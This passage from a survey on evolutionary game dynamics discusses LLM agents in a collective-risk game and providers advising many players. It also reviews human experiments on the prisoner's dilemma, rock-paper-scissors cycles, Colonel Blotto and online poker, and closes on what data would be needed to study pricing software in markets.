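Huynh and colleagues tested more directly whether agents respond to incentives. In their collective-risk game, six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability $p$. An equal share of this target is 20 units per player. For players who care only about average earnings, reaching the target is worthwhile for the group when $p$ is above one half.

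When copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually gave far more than its share. When the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money, all the models except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed, while Luna gave nothing.

Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered stopped most of the contributions at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave clearly more at high risk than at low risk, contributing 7.7 units when the risk was 10 percent and 20.1 when it was 90 percent.

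The models reacted to their partners. When one model played with five scripted partners, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 percent, whereas risk would explain half of the variation for a player that always chose the best reply. The models chose the best reply in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best reply was the equal split, which most of the models made anyway.

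A population can therefore adapt to a higher risk even if none of its agents does. Suppose that half the users have agents that always contribute 20 and the other half have agents that never contribute. If the first kind earns more at high risk, users will switch to it and average contributions will rise, though no individual agent has changed. The agents in the arithmetic market are a real example. They had no memory and received no feedback, yet the population's accuracy moved by more than 50 percentage points in one market.

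### Group size and population size

Huynh and colleagues also applied the Fermi rule to the measured payoffs of their five models, assuming that new models enter so rarely that one model takes over before the next arrives. They kept groups at six players and compared a population of six, which forms a single group, with a population of 30, in which groups form at random.

At moderate and high risk, selection gave the most weight to Qwen3-235B in the population of 6 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in the population of 30. The switch to Gemini already occurred at seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen at both population sizes.

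Qwen often contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. Gemini almost always contributes 20. A group of one such Qwen agent and five Gemini agents therefore contributes 118, which is 2 short of the target. If missing the target carries a 90 percent risk of losing everything, the Qwen agent can expect to keep 2.2 units and each Gemini agent 2.0. All six would have kept 20 if the Qwen agent had contributed 2 units in the last round. In a population of 6, users compare only the agents in this group, so they copy Qwen because its expected payoff is higher.

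In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent, a Gemini agent shares a group with it only 17 percent of the time. The expected payoff is about 16.9 units for a Gemini agent and 2.2 for the Qwen agent, so users copy Gemini. This example is simplified, since groups of one Qwen and five Gemini agents did reach the target in 11 of 30 games.

Larger populations and larger groups can therefore have opposite effects on cooperation. A larger population lets users compare agents from different groups, which exposes the damage a low contributor does. A larger group makes each contribution matter less to the contributor. The winning models stayed the same when the researchers resampled the games, but changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models.

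### One model advising many players

All these selection processes assume that each user switches separately. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens if a provider, such as an AI company, instead chooses instructions for all its clients at once and cares about their average payoff.

Their main example is a one-round prisoner's dilemma with losses. Two cooperators lose 2 each and two defectors lose 4 each. A cooperator who meets a defector loses 5, and the defector loses nothing. One provider advises 90 percent of the players and another advises 10 percent. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect:

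$$\text{large: }0.9(-2)+0.1(-5)=-2.3,\qquad \text{small: }0.9(0)+0.1(-4)=-0.4$$

These are also the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in an ordinary population with 90 percent cooperators, where the replicator equation predicts that defection will take over. The outcome differs here because the large provider decides for all its clients. A single user who switches to defection gains 1.9, but if the provider switches all its clients, they mostly meet each other and lose 4 instead of 2.3. The provider therefore keeps them cooperating, even though its rival's clients do better.

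A provider that advises players in only one role gains no such power, because its clients never play each other. Shaki and colleagues prove that in repeated play, patient providers can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each provider more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Rival providers can therefore sustain cooperation even though they cannot see who advised a particular opponent, but they can also sustain many worse outcomes.

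The model is purely theoretical and assumes that clients always follow the advice and never change provider. If they could switch, many would leave the large provider for the small one. With the payoffs above, the same instructions remain best replies until the small provider reaches 40 percent of the market, and its clients earn more up to that point. The large provider would then keep cooperating only if something other than payoffs kept its clients loyal.

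### Switching costs and brand loyalty

Willis and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out every reason to prefer a model other than its payoff, such as brand loyalty and switching costs. Tewolde and colleagues likewise count only points in the game, although the models they tested differ in price.

A uniform switching cost would make users copy less often in both directions, so the population would move more slowly towards the same outcome. Loyalty to a particular model or attitude, however, acts like an extra payoff for those who keep it, so it can reverse the direction of change. In the large public goods groups, collective users earn only about 0.04 less than selfish ones on the scale from 0 to 1, so loyalty to the collective attitude worth slightly more than that would be enough for its share to start growing.

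Users may also know little about what their peers earn, and so respond only weakly to payoffs. The runs with $\beta=0.25$ give some idea of what happens in that case. In groups of 64, the collective share was 23 to 36 percent, compared with 9 to 19 percent when users responded more strongly. Welfare was still only 19 to 26 percent, because most users were selfish and many collective strategies stop cooperating when too few others cooperate.

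## Observations of people and markets

In the simulations of imitation, the researchers chose the rule for how users copied each other. Real people follow their own rules, so observations are needed to tell whether a population changes as the replicator equation predicts. Most of the useful evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where people play for money and the researcher knows every payoff.

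### The basin of defection in human experiments

In many prisoner's dilemma experiments, two people play repeatedly, and after each round the game continues with a fixed probability $\delta$. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and $\delta$. Each subject played a series of repeated games, usually with a new partner for each game, so the data show how behaviour changes with experience.

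To predict cooperation, Dal Bó and Fréchette use the size of the basin of attraction of "always defect" against grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection. It is the probability of meeting a grim-trigger partner at which the two strategies earn the same. Schaefer proves that this is also the replicator equation's threshold between them. The formula is

$$\text{basin}=\frac{(1-\delta)\,\ell}{1-(1-\delta)(1+g-\ell)},\qquad g=\frac{T-R}{R-P},\quad \ell=\frac{P-S}{R-P}$$

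Here $g$ is the gain from defecting against a cooperator and $\ell$ is the loss from cooperating with a defector, both relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation. If $\delta$ is below $g/(1+g)$, defecting is the better choice even against a partner who is certain to play grim trigger, and defection's basin of attraction is 100 percent.

The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give $g=1$ and $\ell=0.5$. With $\delta=0.75$, a match lasts four rounds on average. Two grim-trigger players earn 12 each, and two defectors earn 4 each. When the two types meet, the defector earns 8 and the grim-trigger player earns 3. Grim trigger therefore earns 4 more than defection against a grim-trigger player and 1 less against a defector, so the basin is 20 percent. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold in four-round matches because it plays identically to grim trigger against these opponents.

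The basin predicts little about people's first game but much more about later ones. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a regression for each stage of experience and calculated how much cooperation each one implies for an early experiment by Roth and Murnighan, in which $g=\ell=0.5$. The table adds the basin for each continuation probability.

| Continuation probability | Basin of "always defect" | First-round cooperation, 1st game | First-round cooperation, 15th game |
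|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 100% | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 62% | 81% |

Cooperation among people starts near one half, regardless of the size of defection's basin of attraction. It then falls where the basin covers every starting share of cooperation, rises where the basin is small, and barely changes where the starting share is close to the basin's edge. The replicator equation predicts this pattern.

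The subjects' actual choices show a similar split. Where the basin was at most one half, 54 percent cooperated at the start of their first game and 56 percent at the start of their seventh. Where it was larger, cooperation fell from 36 to 16 percent.

Some people defect even when defection has a small basin of attraction. In one experiment with a basin of about 23 percent, 44 percent of subjects cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In another, with a basin of about 10 percent, 60 percent did. The replicator equation predicts full cooperation from any starting share of cooperators above the threshold, however large the basin is. In people, however, even when the basin is below one half, a basin ten percentage points smaller goes with about nine points more cooperation in the seventh game.

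### Strategies people use

First-round choices are not enough to identify a player's whole strategy, since a player who cooperates first may or may not punish a later defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore had subjects in another set of experiments specify a complete plan of play. The shares of the main plans are listed here by basin size.

| Basin of "always defect" | Subjects choosing "always defect" | Subjects choosing grim trigger or tit-for-tat |
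|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53% | 11% |
| 81% | 47% | 20% |
| 39% | 25% | 55% |
| 22% | 14% | 56% |
| 16% | 12% | 65% |
| 10% | 22% | 31% |

Both kinds of strategy survive among people in every row, whereas a population that followed the replicator equation would end with one of these columns at zero. The last row breaks the trend, perhaps because its matches were so long that subjects had time for only about seven.

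"Always defect", grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority of strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments where researchers estimated or elicited them. A payoff table with a defector and a conditional cooperator is therefore a reasonable first model of these populations. Win-stay, lose-shift was common among Schaefer's Q-learners but never among people, although the two groups' cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8.

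The way people changed their choices also differs from copying. A subject whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. If the previous match had lasted 15 rounds instead of five, the likelihood rose by about six points. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people update their beliefs about how many others will cooperate. Such a population can have the same threshold as one that copies better earners, because the share of cooperators people must believe in before they expect to earn more by cooperating equals the share at which cooperators start to earn more.

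Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) later applied the basin measure to games with a known last round. They found that the payoffs and length of the game strongly affect how many people cooperate at the start, even though reasoning backwards from the last round implies defection throughout. The basin measure accounts for an important part of this effect, they found.

For 24 of the human treatments, Schaefer compared the basin with the ratio used for Q-learners. The two measures gave opposite predictions in only one treatment, where fewer than half of the subjects cooperated, as the ratio predicted. One case is not enough to tell which measure is better.

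### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma test where a population ends up. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) tested the path a population takes in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*. Groups of eight students played for three minutes at a time, and each player earned the average payoff against the whole group.

The two main games have the same equilibrium: 25 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 50 percent scissors. Measured relative to the payoff for a tie, the wins in the first game are 12, 12 and 6, and the losses are 60, 60 and 30. The product of the losses is larger than the product of the wins, so the replicator equation predicts an outward spiral to the border of the triangle. The second game swaps the sizes of the wins and losses, so the predicted spiral goes inward. A third game reverses which strategy beats which.

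In some periods, players could change their choice at any moment, either instantly or by moving gradually towards a new mix. In others, everyone chose at the same time, once every nine seconds.

When players could move at any moment, the groups cycled in the predicted direction in all three games, and reversing the game reversed the direction of the cycles. In the second game with instant changes, the group's mix crossed a fixed line an average of 24 times per period in the predicted direction and six times in the opposite direction.

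The size of the cycles fits the replicator equation less well. In the first game, the groups never came close to the border. In the second, the cycles were smaller, as predicted, but did not die out. Even in later periods, the mix of shares stayed a straight-line distance of about 0.10 from the equilibrium.

Cason and colleagues compared these results with best-response dynamics. In the first game, moving towards the current best reply leads to a triangular loop inside the border, but the observed cycles were smaller than that too. A noisy version of the rule, in which players usually but not always choose the best reply, fits the observed cycles better.

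The averages over time also support the best-response model. Players following the triangular loop would average 24 percent rock, 31 percent paper and 45 percent scissors. When changes were instant, the groups averaged 25, 32 and 44 percent, closer to the loop's average than to the equilibrium. They earned 49.8 points on average, compared with 48 at the equilibrium and 51.1 on the loop.

Cason and colleagues drew these conclusions from group averages, which do not show which rule each person followed. The design also favoured best responses over imitation. Players had little reason to copy a successful person, because a coloured map on the screen showed what every possible mix would earn at that moment, including strategies nobody was using. They also had little opportunity to do so, because they saw the group's average choice and payoff but not what any other individual chose or earned.

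Cason and colleagues propose that the cycles in the second game may have persisted because players changed their choices in steps that were too large. Noise could also have sustained the cycles, as it did in Galla's simulations, because one person's whim can noticeably move the average in a group of eight.

### Why earlier experiments reported no cycles

Before this experiment, researchers had mostly looked for cycles among people who chose simultaneously. In *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009), subjects played rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy added. Groups of twelve played in random pairs for at least 80 rounds. The data were noisy, and the paper reported no cycles.

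Hoffman and colleagues ran 30 sessions of rock-paper-scissors in which eight people played everyone else in the group for 100 rounds. The payoff was always -1 for a loss and was 0.1, 1 or 3 for a win. Under the rule for the symmetric game, play should spiral outward when a win is worth 0.1, follow closed loops when it is worth 1, and spiral inward when it is worth 3. Play was farthest from equilibrium when a win was worth 0.1, as expected, but they reported no cycles in any of the three games. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins found some evidence of cycles when the same two people kept playing each other, a setting closer to two learners than to a population.

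Whether a study finds cycles also depends on how researchers count them. Cason and colleagues found no significant cycles in their inward-spiral game when players chose simultaneously. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrected two mistakes in their counting method and found significant cycles in all the simultaneous treatments. The earlier reports of no cycles are therefore weak evidence that people had stopped cycling.

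### Colonel Blotto on Facebook

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely see the whole path by which a population's strategies change. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. The player with more troops on a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Kohli, Bachrach and colleagues collected 1,883 games between 632 people for *Colonel Blotto On Facebook*. Each player had 100 troops to divide among five battlefields.

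Tuyls and colleagues built a payoff table from these data for three popular allocations, ignoring the order of the fields:

- 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 always beats 35, 35, 10, 10, 10.
- 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 beats 33, 33, 32, 1, 1 in 90 percent of the possible arrangements.
- 33, 33, 32, 1, 1 always beats 20, 20, 20, 20, 20.

Players used the even allocation 235 times, the allocation with three strong fields 97 times and the allocation with two strong fields 58 times. Among these three, the shares are about 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half, the expected payoffs at this mix are 0.45, 0.74 and 0.30. The replicator equation therefore predicts that the allocation with three strong fields will spread first while the other two decline, and that the population will then follow a closed loop.

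Tuyls and colleagues draw this loop by assuming that players adopt whatever does best. The data cannot confirm this, because a single set of shares does not show how the shares were changing. It also combines games played at different times. If players had gone round the loop many times, the combined shares should be close to the loop's average, which is the rest point (29 percent for the even allocation and about 36 percent for each of the others). The shares are far from that point, so they show no sign of repeated cycles, though players might have completed part of a loop.

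The three allocations also make up only about a tenth of those submitted. Their success also depended on the rest, so the flow in the full population could go in a different direction.

Other counts suggest that selection was weak or had not acted for long. Players put all 100 troops on one field 67 times, although this loses to almost everything. They used the allocation 37, 37, 21, 3, 2 only 17 times, although it beats 73 percent of the submitted allocations. People who had played more games won more often, but this could be either because they learned or because losing players quit. Kohli and colleagues leave the question of how players change their strategies to future work.

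### Poker logs

Poker logs come closer to a record of a changing population. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Analysis of Poker Strategies* (Ponsen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2008) analysed 318,535 games of Texas hold'em played for real money by 20,441 people on one website. It reclassified each player for every 100 games on two measures. Players were "tight" if they voluntarily put money in before the first shared cards in fewer than 25 percent of games, and "loose" otherwise. They were "aggressive" if they bet and raised at least twice as often as they called, and "passive" otherwise.

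These measures give four styles. Ponsen and colleagues averaged the winnings of each style for every combination of players at a table, then applied the replicator equation. With all four styles present, the population had two attractors, both made up mostly of tight-aggressive players. They also used the softmax equation for learners that keep exploring, which gave a single attractor:

| Style | Share at the attractor |
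|---|---|
| Tight-aggressive | 56% |
| Tight-passive | 25% |
| Loose-aggressive | 17% |
| Loose-passive | 2% |

The result depends on which playing styles the analysis includes. When Ponsen and colleagues left out tight-passive play, they found an attractor where loose-aggressive play was slightly more common than tight-aggressive play. The attractor disappeared when they included all four styles.

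Ponsen and colleagues cite poker experts in support of the model, since experts also favour tight-aggressive play and consider loose-passive play the worst style. But the experts' view supports the model only on which style wins money, not on how players change. Ponsen and colleagues never compare the flow with how the shares actually moved, although their logs may allow it because they classify the same people repeatedly.

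Even that comparison would have a problem, because a person who copies a winning style does not acquire the winner's skill. Experiments with programs avoid this problem because a copied program plays exactly as the original does. If better players tend to be tight and aggressive, that style's average winnings overstate what a loose-passive player would gain by switching to it. The share of loose-passive players could also fall without anyone changing style, because they lose their money and leave.

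### Evidence from markets

To test the replicator equation directly in the field, researchers need the share of each type over time, the payoffs of each type, and the reason for each switch. The shares and payoffs show whether the shares move as predicted. The reasons are necessary because people who copy better earners can move in the same direction as people who work out a best reply. None of the studies of people described here has all three kinds of data.

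| Data | Shares over time | Payoffs by type | Reasons for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes, for first-round choices | Set by the experimenters | Inferred from earlier matches |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Yes | Set by the experimenters | Inferred from group averages |
| Colonel Blotto | Only combined totals | Calculated from the rules | Unknown |
| Online poker | Possible from the logs, but not reported | Estimated from winnings | Unknown |

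Studying sellers who adopt pricing software, the closest real counterpart to the pricing game between pretrained sellers, would require the same three kinds of data. A researcher would need to know which program and settings each seller used each month, and what the seller earned after paying for the software. Prices alone would not be enough, because if they rose after sellers adopted such programs, the sellers might have been switching to programs that collude, or the programs might have learned to collude after installation. To separate these explanations, the researcher could check whether prices also rose among sellers who kept the same program.

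Sellers' reasons for switching programs are harder to observe. They may copy a profitable rival, follow a vendor's advice or choose the cheapest subscription. A vendor may also update every client's program at once, which changes the whole population without any seller making a choice. A marketplace could test for copying by showing a random half of its sellers how much users of each program earn. If only those sellers switched to the programs that earn more, the information must have caused the switch.

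In both the human experiments and the simulations, smaller basins of defection favour cooperation, and cycles can persist around a rest point that should be stable. The experiments provide no evidence on how operators choose between learned agents, because the subjects were changing their own play.
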